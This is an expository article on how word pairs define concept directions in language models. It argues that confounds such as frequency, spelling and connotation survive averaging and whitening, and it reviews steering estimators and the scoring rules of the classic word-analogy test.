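# Confounds in the Word Pairs Used to Define Concept Directions

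## How word pairs define a concept direction

In a model that stores words as vectors (lists of numbers), a concept direction is a vector that represents one property of language, such as the tense of a verb or the sex of the person a noun refers to. Researchers often estimate it from word pairs such as king/queen and actor/actress by subtracting the first word's vector from the second's and averaging the differences. They can then use the average to detect the property in a text, or add it to a model's internal state to change the output. This method assumes that the two words in a pair differ only in that property, which is true of few real pairs. "Actress" has a suffix that "actor" lacks and is rarer, and many people use "actor" for women too. The difference between the two vectors may reflect any of these facts as well as sex.

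### Word vectors and the softmax rule

Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single fixed vector, called a static word embedding, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that differences between word vectors were surprisingly regular. For example, king minus queen was close to man minus woman. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) suggests that this finding helped make linear representations a prominent idea. The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent concepts as directions. The survey counted five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

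A language model works on tokens, the units of its vocabulary, each of which is a whole word or a piece of one. LLaMA-2, the model in most of what follows, has 32,000 of them. The model turns the text so far, x, into one vector λ(x). Each token y has a vector of its own, γ(y), its unembedding vector. To score y as the next token, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities:

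$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The model divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. That sum is the same for every token and cancels when one compares two of them:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

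Suppose the text is "Long live the" and the right-hand side equals 2. Then "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "king". If it equals −2, "king" is about 7.4 times as probable as "queen". The difference vector is thus the only thing about the two words that affects the model's choice between them. Anything that makes one word more likely than the other in a given text has to act through this vector. That includes how common each word is overall, because the rule has no separate term for frequency.

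### Changing one factor alone

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalize the old observation about king and queen by defining a concept as a factor that one can change in isolation. For example, one can change the sex and keep the language, as in king/queen or roi/reine, or change the language and keep the sex, as in king/roi or queen/reine. They consider only concepts with two values and fix the order of those values, so male/female and female/male have opposite signs.

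A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in the value of the concept. Write Y(0) for the first word and Y(1) for the second. The definition requires that the difference vectors of all such pairs lie on one ray:

$$\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0)) \in \{\alpha\,\bar\gamma_W : \alpha>0\}$$

Here W is the concept and γ̄_W is its direction. Queen minus king may be longer or shorter than woman minus man, but it has to point the same way. If the condition holds, the equation above for king and queen applies to every pair for W, with the same direction and only the factor α changing. We can then use one vector to determine, for any text, whether the model gives king or queen the higher probability, and do the same for roi and reine.

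No real set of pairs meets the condition exactly, and Park and colleagues expect it to hold only approximately. They therefore estimate the direction as the mean of the n difference vectors,

$$\tilde\gamma_W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\gamma(y_i(1))-\gamma(y_i(0))\big],$$

and rescale it to length one, measuring length with what they call the causal inner product, an adjusted measure of lengths and angles that should make freely varying concepts perpendicular.

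The scheme has limits even with good word pairs. Lee and colleagues point out that the formal results cover only the model's last layer, where the softmax rule applies. Some features also have no opposite to pair them with. The survey's example is *Golden Gate Bridge*. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the framework to such features, using the property of being about an animal as its example.

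### Why pairs should beat a trained probe

The usual alternative to word pairs is a linear probe. Researchers collect texts with and without the property, record the model's internal vectors for them, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier will use any difference between the groups that helps separate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe for part of speech can succeed by detecting word frequency, because the two are correlated. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that directions from trained classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such correlations.

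Park and colleagues claim that a concept direction defined by counterfactual pairs does not pick up correlated concepts. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could learn that correlation and mix some maleness into its direction. The direction from counterfactual pairs would not contain maleness, since each pair changes only the language. Park and colleagues suggest that one might view this direction as an ideal probe.

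This argument is good if the pairs are exact, but it makes the result depend on the word list rather than the texts. A correlation across texts drops out because the pairs hold the correlated property fixed, but any other property that changes *within* the pairs remains, and the definition doesn't rule it out. If every French word in an English/French list is also the rarer token of its pair, the difference vectors could all lie on one ray and satisfy the definition, yet the ray would point toward "French and rare".

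This approach depends on whether exact pairs exist, and researchers who work with such pairs are fairly open about the difficulty of finding them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, developed a theory of why difference vectors become parallel during training. The theory assumes that every combination of concept values has its own token, which guarantees pairs that differ in exactly one concept. They make this assumption for simplicity and note that it might fail in real models. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, reuse the 27 concepts of the 2023 experiment and stress that such pairs are hard to construct. Park, Nief and two colleagues (2026), three of whom wrote the original paper, now say in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that it is unclear what makes an ideal probe, and they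 call freedom from entanglement with other concepts "a stringent requirement".

Written words differ in incidental properties such as spelling and frequency, and a model trained on text is likely to register those differences. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, observe that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, so researchers can rarely match two images on everything but the number. They write that text avoids this problem by abstracting such properties away, which is true of stroke width but not of spelling or frequency.

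The problem remains when researchers replace single words with whole prompts. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the direction along which a model declines to answer. Researchers estimate this direction by subtracting the model's average internal state for one set of queries from its average for another, so any unintended difference between the sets can end up in the estimate. The paper addresses this by building pairs of queries from a shared template and changing only one slot.

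### The experiment on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their definition with 27 concepts on the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, whose unembedding vectors have 4,096 numbers each. Most of the pairs came from BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set of 2016, which lists word pairs by relation. In the main text, they count 22 concepts from BATS. According to the appendix, however, eight lists, including the four language lists, came from ChatGPT-4, and the country/capital list came from a public file, which leaves 18 from BATS.

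They kept only words that are single tokens for LLaMA-2, and the lists are short, with 641 pairs in all and a median of 21 per concept. Noun/plural has the most pairs (63), English/French has 46, male/female has 11, the prefix un- has 5, and pronoun/possessive (he/his) has 4. Liu and colleagues, who worked with Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, list 52 pairs for male/female and 50 for un-. In a test on the Pythia models, they took the vector at the last token of each word, which also works for words of several tokens.

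| Concept | Example pair | Pairs in Park and colleagues | Pairs in Liu and colleagues | What else changes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male/female | actor/actress | 11 | 52 | suffix; "actor" can also cover both sexes |
| English/French | April/avril | 46 | 116 | capital letter |
| frequent/infrequent | bad/terrible | 32 | 86 | intensity |
| small/big | brief/long | 20 | 25 | "long" is the default term, as in "how long?" |
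| verb/verb + er | begin/beginner | 14 | 50 | a beginner is a novice |
| adjective/un + adjective | able/unable | 5 | 50 | favorable to unfavorable |
| lower/upper case | always/Always | 34 | 73 | usual position in the sentence |
| thing/part | bus/seats | 13 | 50 | singular to plural |

In their leave-one-out alignment test, Park and colleagues set aside each pair in turn, estimated the direction from the other pairs in the list, and projected the remaining pair's difference vector onto it. Leaving the pair out matters a lot with lists this short. For example, five difference vectors of equal length at right angles to one another have no common direction, but each has a cosine of 1/√5, about 0.45, with the average of all five because it is part of that average. Its cosine with the average of the other four is zero.

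For comparison, they projected the differences of 100,000 random word pairs onto the same directions. The real pairs lay substantially further along their direction than the random ones for every concept except thing/part, for which they found no common direction. The appendix words this exception more loosely, as "some concepts, such as" thing/part. The failure is useful because it shows that the procedure does not find a direction in just any list of related words.

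This test is convincing evidence that the pairs share a direction, but weak evidence about what they have in common. Random word pairs have no systematic property in common, so a list that aligns better than they do has some shared property. Eleven male/female pairs could align because the second word is female, or partly because it is the rarer one, or because several of the second words end in -ess. Leaving one pair out removes only that pair's contribution. If the other ten have the same confound, the direction still contains it, and this increases the held-out pair's alignment with the direction.

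Later work has reproduced the alignment without settling this question. Jiang and colleagues simulated data in which the two members of each pair differ in exactly one variable, and measured average cosines of 0.97 and above among the difference vectors of a concept. They also found clear alignment within concepts in LLaMA-2, using the 2023 word pairs, but the cosines were lower. They attributed the gap to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension, but word pairs that differ in more than one variable would also produce a gap.

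Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, ran the same estimate and leave-one-out test on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 28 language contrasts and three other concepts. In Qwen3-4B, which they discuss in detail, male/female separated cleanly from random pairs, most language contrasts separated partly, and contrasts between close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish separated only weakly. They call their translations "approximate counterfactual pairs" and take the consistency across contrasts and models as a sign that quirks of the words do not explain everything. They may be right, but they drew the pairs for all three models from the same translations, so a quirk of the translations would also be consistent across models.

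### Reading the pairs

The word pair April/avril differs in case as well as language, because English capitalizes the names of months and French does not. Lower/upper case is a separate concept in the same experiment. The case difference may not matter to someone who only wants to recognize French, since sparing use of capitals is arguably part of what makes a text French. It is a confound for someone who wants to change a model's vocabulary but not its capitalization. Park and colleagues found that their case direction is noticeably aligned with every language direction except French/Spanish, which suggests that the overlap is real. They offer capitalization rules as a possible reason, since French and Spanish have similar ones while German capitalizes all its nouns.

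The list of 32 word pairs is meant to capture how common a word is, and each pair contains a common word and an uncommon synonym. In the pair bad/terrible, "terrible" is rarer than "bad" but also stronger in meaning. If the rarer synonym tends to be the stronger word, which seems likely, at least for adjectives, the average of the pairs mixes rarity with intensity.

Frequency is the intended concept in this list and intensity is the confound, whereas frequency would be a confound in lists such as male/female or English/French. It does seem to affect other concept directions. Under the ordinary Euclidean inner product, the frequent/infrequent direction overlaps with those of many concepts that should be unrelated to it, and the causal inner product makes this overlap much smaller.

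A confound is any property other than the intended concept in which the two words of a pair differ. The confounds that matter for word pairs are of four kinds: frequency, word form, tokenization and connotation. One word may be more common than the other, and a model that predicts words has to encode that difference somewhere. Word form includes spelling, capitalization, endings and part of speech. For example, "actress" adds a suffix to "actor", and French "avril" lacks the capital of "April". Tokenization can differ because the model's vocabulary may contain one word whole and the other only in pieces, or may use a short word as a piece of longer, unrelated ones. Connotation covers differences in shades of meaning and usage, such as the extra force of "terrible" or the markedness of "actress", since "actor" can refer to either sex.

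## The algebra of averaging difference vectors

Averaging removes some confounds from a concept direction and leaves others at full size, depending on whether the confound points the same way in most of the pairs. In a male/female list, only king/queen changes its first letter from k to q, so ten other pairs will dilute that change. If the female word is rarer in nearly every pair, the average will contain that difference in frequency however many pairs there are.

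### What remains in the mean

Write the difference vector of pair i as a sum of three parts:

$$d_i = c + s + r_i$$

Here c is the vector for the intended concept, s is the systematic confound, and r_i is the remainder specific to pair i, which averages to zero over all the pairs that could have been collected. A confound can be systematic without being present in every pair, and a real one usually contributes to both s and r_i. Suppose the second word is rarer by one unit in eight pairs out of ten and more common by one unit in the other two. The average difference is 0.6 units of rarity, which is part of s, and each pair's deviation from 0.6 is part of its r_i.

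The mean of n difference vectors is

$$\bar d = c + s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

The number of pairs affects only the last term. If the remainders are independent and each has length ℓ, the expected squared length of their average is ℓ²/n. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the total variance of a related estimator, the mean of some concept examples minus the mean of N random examples, similarly falls as 1/N. The theorem treats the concept examples as fixed, so anything peculiar to them stays in the result however large N becomes.

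For a worked example, let c have length 1, let s have length 0.4 at right angles to c, and let every remainder have length 3, with no preferred direction. The expected squared length of the mean is 1 + 0.16 + 9/n, so its cosine with the true concept is about

$$\cos(\bar d, c) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.16 + 9/n}}$$

| Number of pairs | Cosine without the systematic confound | Cosine with it |
|---|---|---|
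| 1 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 11 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 46 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.925 |
| limit | 1 | 0.928 |

The list sizes of 11 and 46 come from the male/female and English/French lists in the LLaMA-2 experiment. The vector lengths are invented, but a remainder three times as long as the concept is plausible. With a remainder that long, two difference vectors from the same list have a cosine of 1.16/10.16, or about 0.11. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, note that in static embeddings the difference vectors of a relation tend to be closer to orthogonal than to parallel, though they align better than chance.

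With 11 pairs, the remainders cause most of the error and the confound hardly matters, but with 1,000 pairs the confound causes nearly all of it. The limit of 0.928 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees between the estimate and the concept, which adding more similar pairs will not reduce. Past a few hundred pairs, adding more mostly improves the estimate of c + s.

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports the same division after deliberately corrupting some of the examples used to compute a steering vector, which is a vector added to a model's internal state to change its output. Random corruption and swapped labels changed the vector's length but did not systematically change its direction. The algebra predicts this for swapped labels. Reversing a fraction p of the pairs changes the expected mean to (1 − 2p)(c + s), which is shorter but points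 the same way as long as p is below one half. Coordinated corruption, in which the bad examples share a behavior of their own, did change the vector's direction.

The same experiment included a robust estimator, an average that discounts outliers. It handled random and mislabeled data until about 40% of the examples were bad, but it only partly corrected for coordinated corruption. In one case, where the unwanted behavior was correlated with the intended one, it moved the estimate closer to the unwanted behavior. A robust estimator is therefore unlikely to remove a confound that most word pairs share, because sharing the confound does not make any of them an outlier.

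### Why consistent pairs prove little

The leave-one-out test compares each pair's difference vector with the mean of the others. In expectation, their inner product is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_i\cdot \bar d_{-i}\big] = |c+s|^2 = 1 + 0.16 = 1.16$$

The remainders drop out because pair i's remainder is independent of the rest. Without the confound the value would be 1, so the confound makes the list look 16% more consistent. If one rescales the direction to length one, as Park and colleagues do, the confound raises the average projection in a list of 11 pairs from about 0.73 to 0.81. Random word pairs project to about zero on average with or without the confound, so the contaminated list stands out from them more clearly than a clean one would.

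A confound can also lower the agreement if it points partly against the concept. In general, the agreement is 1 + 2c·s + 0.16, which falls below 1 when c·s is less than −0.08. Nobody can tell from the final number alone whether it is high because the concept is strong or because a confound has added to it.

Better statistics on the same difference vectors won't separate the concept c from the confound s, because adding any vector v to c and subtracting it from s leaves every difference vector unchanged. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) relies on a similar lemma, that different mixtures of underlying concepts can produce the same difference vector. The paper uses it to show that the difference vector alone cannot determine whether steering will promote the target concept more than the unwanted ones.

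*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity with the pair king/queen. The pair could represent a change from male to female, from words starting with k to words starting with q, or from one playing card to the next one down. Adding man/woman and actor/actress rules out the letters and the cards, but not any other difference that all three pairs share.

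### How differences in usage enter the vectors

The algebra allows s to be any vector at all, and it remains to explain why real word vectors would have components for beekeeping, formality or rarity. For static embeddings, the explanation lies in what the training fits. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, a word vector w and a context vector u, from counts of which words occur near each other. The relevant statistic is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

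$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from an earlier result by Levy and Goldberg, that word2vec's training objective is at its optimum when w_i·u_j equals PMI(i, j) minus a constant. Subtracting the equation for "king" from the one for "queen" gives

$$(w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}})\cdot u_j = \log\frac{p(j \mid \text{queen})}{p(j \mid \text{king})}$$

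The constant cancels, and so does the frequency of the context word j. Suppose a word near "queen" is ten times as likely to be "bee" as a word near "king" is. Then the right-hand side is log 10, or about 2.3, and something in the difference vector must produce this number. One such equation holds for every word in the vocabulary, whether the contexts of "queen" and "king" differ because of sex, beekeeping, formality or the period in which each word was popular.

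Overall frequency is a special case. The probability of "queen" itself does not appear in the ratio, so in this idealized word2vec a rare word differs from a common one only if it also occurs in different surroundings. Language models differ here. By Bayes's rule, the log ratio that the softmax rule assigns to queen and king splits into two terms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid \text{queen})}{P(x\mid \text{king})} + \log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}$$

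The last term depends only on the two words' frequencies, so it is the same for every text x. If "king" is five times as common as "queen", the term equals −1.6, and in a well-calibrated model the difference between the two unembedding vectors has to produce this value.

Allen and Hospedales were after something further, namely why the difference vectors of an analogy are parallel. They proposed that "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen" together, meaning that the same words tend to occur around either combination. Their theorem, rearranged, is

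$$(w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}}) - (w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}}) = f(\rho + \delta)$$

where f is a linear map from PMI values to word vectors. The paraphrase error ρ has one entry for each context word j, the log of p(j | queen, man) over p(j | woman, king). The term δ collects the statistical dependence between the words within each combination. In the notation used above, the left-hand side is the remainder of one pair minus the remainder of the other, because c and s cancel. A systematic confound adds nothing to the error in this theorem. Even if the theory were entirely right, it would explain why difference vectors line up without saying that they line up because of the intended concept.

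Fournier and Dunbar argue that this explanation is wrong. They trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, with settings that bring it as close as possible to fitting PMI directly, and compared its word vectors with those the linear map predicts. The correlation averaged 0.643 over the ten thousand most frequent words and was 0.825 for "king", which they concede may be linear enough. The results for paraphrases were much worse. Only 16% of the word combinations that the BATS analogies require, such as "king" with "woman", occurred within the same five-word window. The paraphrase error is undefined for the rest, yet the vectors did about as well as expected on the analogies.

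For each combination whose error could be computed, Fournier and Dunbar ranked 100 million others by how closely they paraphrased it. If paraphrasing explained the analogies, "man" with "queen" should rank near the top for "king" with "woman". For most relations, the true partner typically ranked in the millions.

This is a convincing argument against paraphrases as the cause of parallel difference vectors. The usage equation still holds in a weaker form, because it needs only the approximate fit to PMI. With a correlation of 0.64, the linear prediction accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variation in a typical word's coordinates, so the training procedure itself could explain much of the rest.

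Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive parallel differences without any paraphrases. They describe each word by a list of two-valued attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not, adjective or noun, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. The PMI of two words is then a sum with one term per attribute. Word vectors fitted to it take the form

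$$w_i = a_0 + \sum_k \alpha_i^{k}\, a_k, \qquad \alpha_i^{k} = \pm 1$$

with one fixed vector a_k for each attribute. When two words are subtracted, every attribute on which they agree cancels, and every attribute on which they differ leaves its own vector behind, doubled. If "actress" differs from "actor" in sex and in markedness, the difference vector is the sum of a sex vector and a markedness vector. Averaging it with other pairs that differ in both keeps both.

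This amounts to the decomposition into c and s, derived from assumptions about text. It also suggests which confounds to worry about, because an embedding with few dimensions mainly captures the attributes that most strongly affect co-occurrence. In simulations, analogies still held when random noise was added to the co-occurrence counts and 85% of the vocabulary was removed, and Korchinski and colleagues report good agreement with Wikipedia statistics. Independence is still a strong assumption. Real attributes interact. For example, being royal presumably changes which words a feminine noun occurs with. These interactions would end up in the remainders.

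### What whitening does to a confound

All the cosines so far assume ordinary Euclidean geometry, which has no special standing in a language model. Park and colleagues point out that one can multiply every unembedding vector by any invertible matrix A, compensate in the text vectors λ(x), and leave every probability unchanged. Their causal inner product is a proposal for a better geometry:

$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, b$$

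Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Using this inner product is the same as multiplying all vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), a step called whitening, and then measuring ordinary angles. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which applies whitening to a test for bias in word embeddings, explains that whitening compresses directions in which the vectors vary a lot and expands those in which they vary little.

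Whitening cannot remove a systematic confound. It is an invertible linear map, so whitening the mean gives the same result as averaging the whitened difference vectors, and s is still in there. What changes is its size relative to c. Suppose c and s lie along two principal axes of the covariance matrix, with variances v_c and v_s. To obtain a steering vector, Park and colleagues multiply the concept direction by the full inverse covariance, which divides each component by its variance:

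$$\frac{\text{confound}}{\text{concept}} = 0.4 \times \frac{v_c}{v_s}$$

If the concept has variance 0.25, a confound of variance 4 shrinks from 0.4 to 0.4/16 = 0.025 of the concept's size, while a confound of variance 0.05 grows from 0.4 to 0.4 × 5 = 2 times the concept's size. Whitening alone has a milder effect because it divides by the standard deviation rather than the variance.

| Variance of the confound | Size relative to the concept, before | After whitening | In the steering vector |
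|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 2 |

Under the causal inner product, the limit on the cosine with the true concept rises from 0.928 to 0.995 for the high-variance confound and falls to about 0.75 for the low-variance one. The factor of 2 somewhat overstates the harm in steering, because tokens differ little along the low-variance confound's axis. For two tokens one standard deviation apart, the unwanted change in relative score is 0.89 times the wanted change.

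Frequency is probably a high-variance confound, since every token has a frequency and frequencies differ enormously. That would fit the finding that whitening reduces the overlap between the frequent/infrequent direction and other concepts. A feminine suffix may well be a low-variance confound, since few of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens have one. If so, whitening would reduce the share of a male/female direction that reflects frequency but increase the share that reflects "-ess".

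How far this happens in practice depends on the model. Park and colleagues found that Euclidean geometry made most freely varying concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2 but did not capture such structure in Gemma-2B. Nguyen and Leng measured the spread of the token vectors in the 7B and 13B chat versions of LLaMA-2. The singular values (the square roots of the variances, up to a constant) fell in a narrow range once the largest and smallest 1% were left out. Variances as far apart as 4 and 0.05 should therefore be rare in those models, though frequency could be among the excluded extremes.

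The amounts, 0.025 and 2, also depend on a choice that Park and colleagues call unprincipled. Their theorem leaves one free positive number for each concept, collected in a diagonal matrix D, and they set all of them to 1. Other values would change the amounts. The theorem also assumes that freely varying concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This is doubtful for language and frequency in LLaMA-2, since about 90% of the training text is English, so French tokens are presumably rarer on the whole. Near-orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence that the assumptions hold, because random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

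### The mean compared with other estimators

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean is the optimal steering vector in one particular sense. Among all fixed vectors v, it minimizes the expected squared distance between the second member of a pair and the first member plus v:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|h_{+} - h_{-} - v\big|^2$$

With the decomposition above, the minimum is at v = c + s, so the mean is the best constant shift from "actor" words to "actress" words, including their differences in suffix and rarity. The paper does say that the result depends on the quality of the dataset.

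The main alternative to averaging is the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean. For difference vectors, this removes both c and s, leaving only the variation among the remainders. Im and Li describe the extreme case in which all difference vectors are equal, so the mean recovers the shift exactly and the principal component is undefined.

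*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a variant that avoids this. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves plus and minus half the difference vector, so the part common to all pairs remains. If the remainders in the worked example are orthogonal to one another and to c + s, this variant returns exactly the direction of the mean, which includes the confound.

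The first principal component can also do worse than the mean. If the example includes an idiosyncratic confound of length 1.5 that points one way in half of the pairs and the opposite way in the other half, averaging cancels it. But the variation along the confound's axis is 1.5² = 2.25, compared with 1.16 along c + s, so the first principal component will point along the confound and miss the concept altogether.

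Something like this may have happened in Im and Li's tests. They steered a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model toward seven behaviors and measured its answers to two-option questions. The mean did best on all seven. For refusal it reached 90% accuracy, against 64% for the principal component of the differences, and for self-awareness 80% against 32%. On the corrigibility questions, which concern a model's willingness to accept correction, the principal component was nearly at right angles to the direction that separated good answers from bad. The two prompts in each pair end in different answer letters, so if the desired answer was A for some questions and B for others, the letter was an alternating confound. The mean may still have contained systematic confounds, since c + s can change behavior just as c can.

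Nguyen and Leng propose a third estimator, which they call SAND. It divides each difference vector by its length before adding them up:

$$\hat v \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i}{|d_i|}$$

They derive it by maximum likelihood, assuming that the rescaled difference vectors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution (roughly a bell curve on a sphere) centered on the concept direction. They apply it to a model's internal states instead of its unembedding vectors. One version uses Euclidean length, and the other multiplies by the covariance matrix to the power +1/2 before measuring length, because internal states transform inversely to unembedding vectors.

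A systematic confound violates the assumption about the scatter. If every pair contains s, the vectors scatter around c + s, and the estimate converges to c + s. In the worked example, all difference vectors have about the same length, so SAND and the mean coincide. SAND is better when a few difference vectors are much longer than the rest. Raising one remainder out of 11 from 3 to 12 lowers the mean's cosine with the concept from 0.71 to 0.57, but SAND's only to 0.69. SAND therefore helps when a short list contains one odd pair, but it doesn't protect against a confound, such as rarity, that is present in every pair.

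In practice, SAND and the plain mean give similar directions. For truthfulness and utility, Nguyen and Leng found that both versions of SAND agreed far better with the plain mean than with the principal component, even with only six example questions. They then applied SAND and the principal component to the 2023 word lists and steered LLaMA-2-7B at its last layer. SAND raised "queen" relative to "king" and "King" relative to "king", as intended, while the principal component had the opposite effect on both pairs.

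That comparison puts the principal component at a slight disadvantage because its sign is arbitrary (if v is a solution, so is −v). *EasySteer* checks which way the positive examples lie and flips the vector if necessary, which might have fixed both failures. Flipping would not have fixed the French/Spanish direction, where the principal component changed the odds of a capital letter when it should have had no effect on them.

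*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes another advantage of the mean. It requires only subtraction and averaging, with no notion of length or angle. Changing coordinates by an invertible matrix A multiplies the mean by A, so the result is the same vector written in the new coordinates. Finding a principal component requires a geometry to rank directions by variance, and SAND requires one to measure lengths, so a different geometry can change either result.

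In the worked example, too, a linear change of coordinates would alter the length of 0.4, the right angle and the limit of 0.928. The inner product λ(x)·s, which is the confound's contribution to the model's choice between the two words in a given text, would stay the same.

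## The king, man, woman and queen test under changed rules

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that king − man + woman gives a vector very close to queen. This is the best-known evidence that word pairs share a direction. The difference woman − man is usually interpreted as a change of sex, so adding it to king produces the female counterpart. The demonstration became a standard benchmark, the analogy test, in which a program uses vector arithmetic to find the fourth word of "a is to b as c is to ?" When later researchers changed the scoring rules, most of the correct answers disappeared, though some sign of a shared direction remained.

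### The formulas and the rule about input words

For "man is to king as woman is to ?", the additive formula searches the vocabulary for the word x whose vector has the largest cosine with the sum:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(x,\ \text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman})$$

Most test software first rescales every vector to length one. The formula then picks the same word as

$$\arg\max_x \big[\cos(x,\text{king}) - \cos(x,\text{man}) + \cos(x,\text{woman})\big]$$

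because the length of the sum is the same for every candidate. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proposed a multiplicative formula that uses the same three similarities:

$$\arg\max_x \frac{\cos(x,\text{king})\,\cos(x,\text{woman})}{\cos(x,\text{man}) + 0.001}$$

The constant prevents division by zero. Multiplying keeps one large similarity from dominating the score.

Both formulas normally come with a rule that the answer can't be one of the three input words. Mikolov and colleagues stated this rule, but Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, suspected that few people knew of it. For example, Simon (2021), in *How do I subtract and add vectors with gensim KeyedVectors?*, asked on a popular software library's forum why the word closest to king − man + woman was "king", with a cosine of 0.80. The reply explained that Simon's code, unlike the library's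 own analogy function, could return an input word as the answer.

### Why the sum stays near king

Man and woman have very similar vectors. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) reports a cosine of 0.77 between them in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, where random pairs average 0.13. If both vectors have length one, woman − man has a length of only √(2 − 2 × 0.77), or about 0.68. The other cosines in the following example are illustrative.

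| Candidate | Cosine with king | With man | With woman | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| queen | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| woman | 0.13 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| man | 0.23 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Under the additive formula, king scores 1 for its similarity to itself and the difference vector subtracts only 0.10, so king ranks first. If the rule excludes king, queen ranks first with 0.80, of which 0.65 is its similarity to king. The difference vector widens queen's lead over monarch from 0.01 to 0.16, but queen would have ranked first without it because it was already the closest remaining word to king.

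For queen to beat king under the additive formula, the vectors have to satisfy

$$(\text{queen}-\text{king})\cdot(\text{woman}-\text{man}) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\text{queen}-\text{king}|^2$$

The step from man to woman has to cover more than half of the distance from king to queen. In the example, it covers only 0.30 of a distance of 0.84. The two difference vectors have a cosine of 0.44, but passing the test would require 0.62. If man and woman were as far apart as king and queen, the required cosine would be 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Two difference vectors can therefore be much more similar than chance would produce and still fail the test once king is allowed as an answer.

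With the rule in place, the test errs in the other direction. Korchinski and colleagues work out an idealized case with four words and two attributes, royalty and sex. Each word has its own vector in three dimensions, but a two-dimensional embedding keeps only the stronger attribute, royalty, so man and woman share a vector, as do king and queen. The difference woman − man is then zero, and king − man + woman fits king and queen equally well. Because the rule removes king, the answer is queen, which is scored as fully correct even though the embedding contains no information about sex.

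### Scores when the input words are allowed

Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and ran both formulas on the Google test set, which has 19,544 questions about 14 relations. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, did the same for the additive formula with GloVe vectors, and also used a Microsoft Research (MSR) set of 8,000 grammatical questions. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used BATS, a harder set of 98,000 questions.

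| Study | Vectors | Questions | Formula | Correct with the rule | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissim and colleagues | word2vec | Google | additive | 74% | 21% |
| Nissim and colleagues | word2vec | Google | multiplicative | 75% | 47% |
| Schluter | GloVe | Google | additive | 72% | 19% |
| Schluter | GloVe | MSR | additive | 62% | 12% |
| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe | BATS | additive | 26% | 6% |
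| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe | BATS | multiplicative | 27% | 15% |

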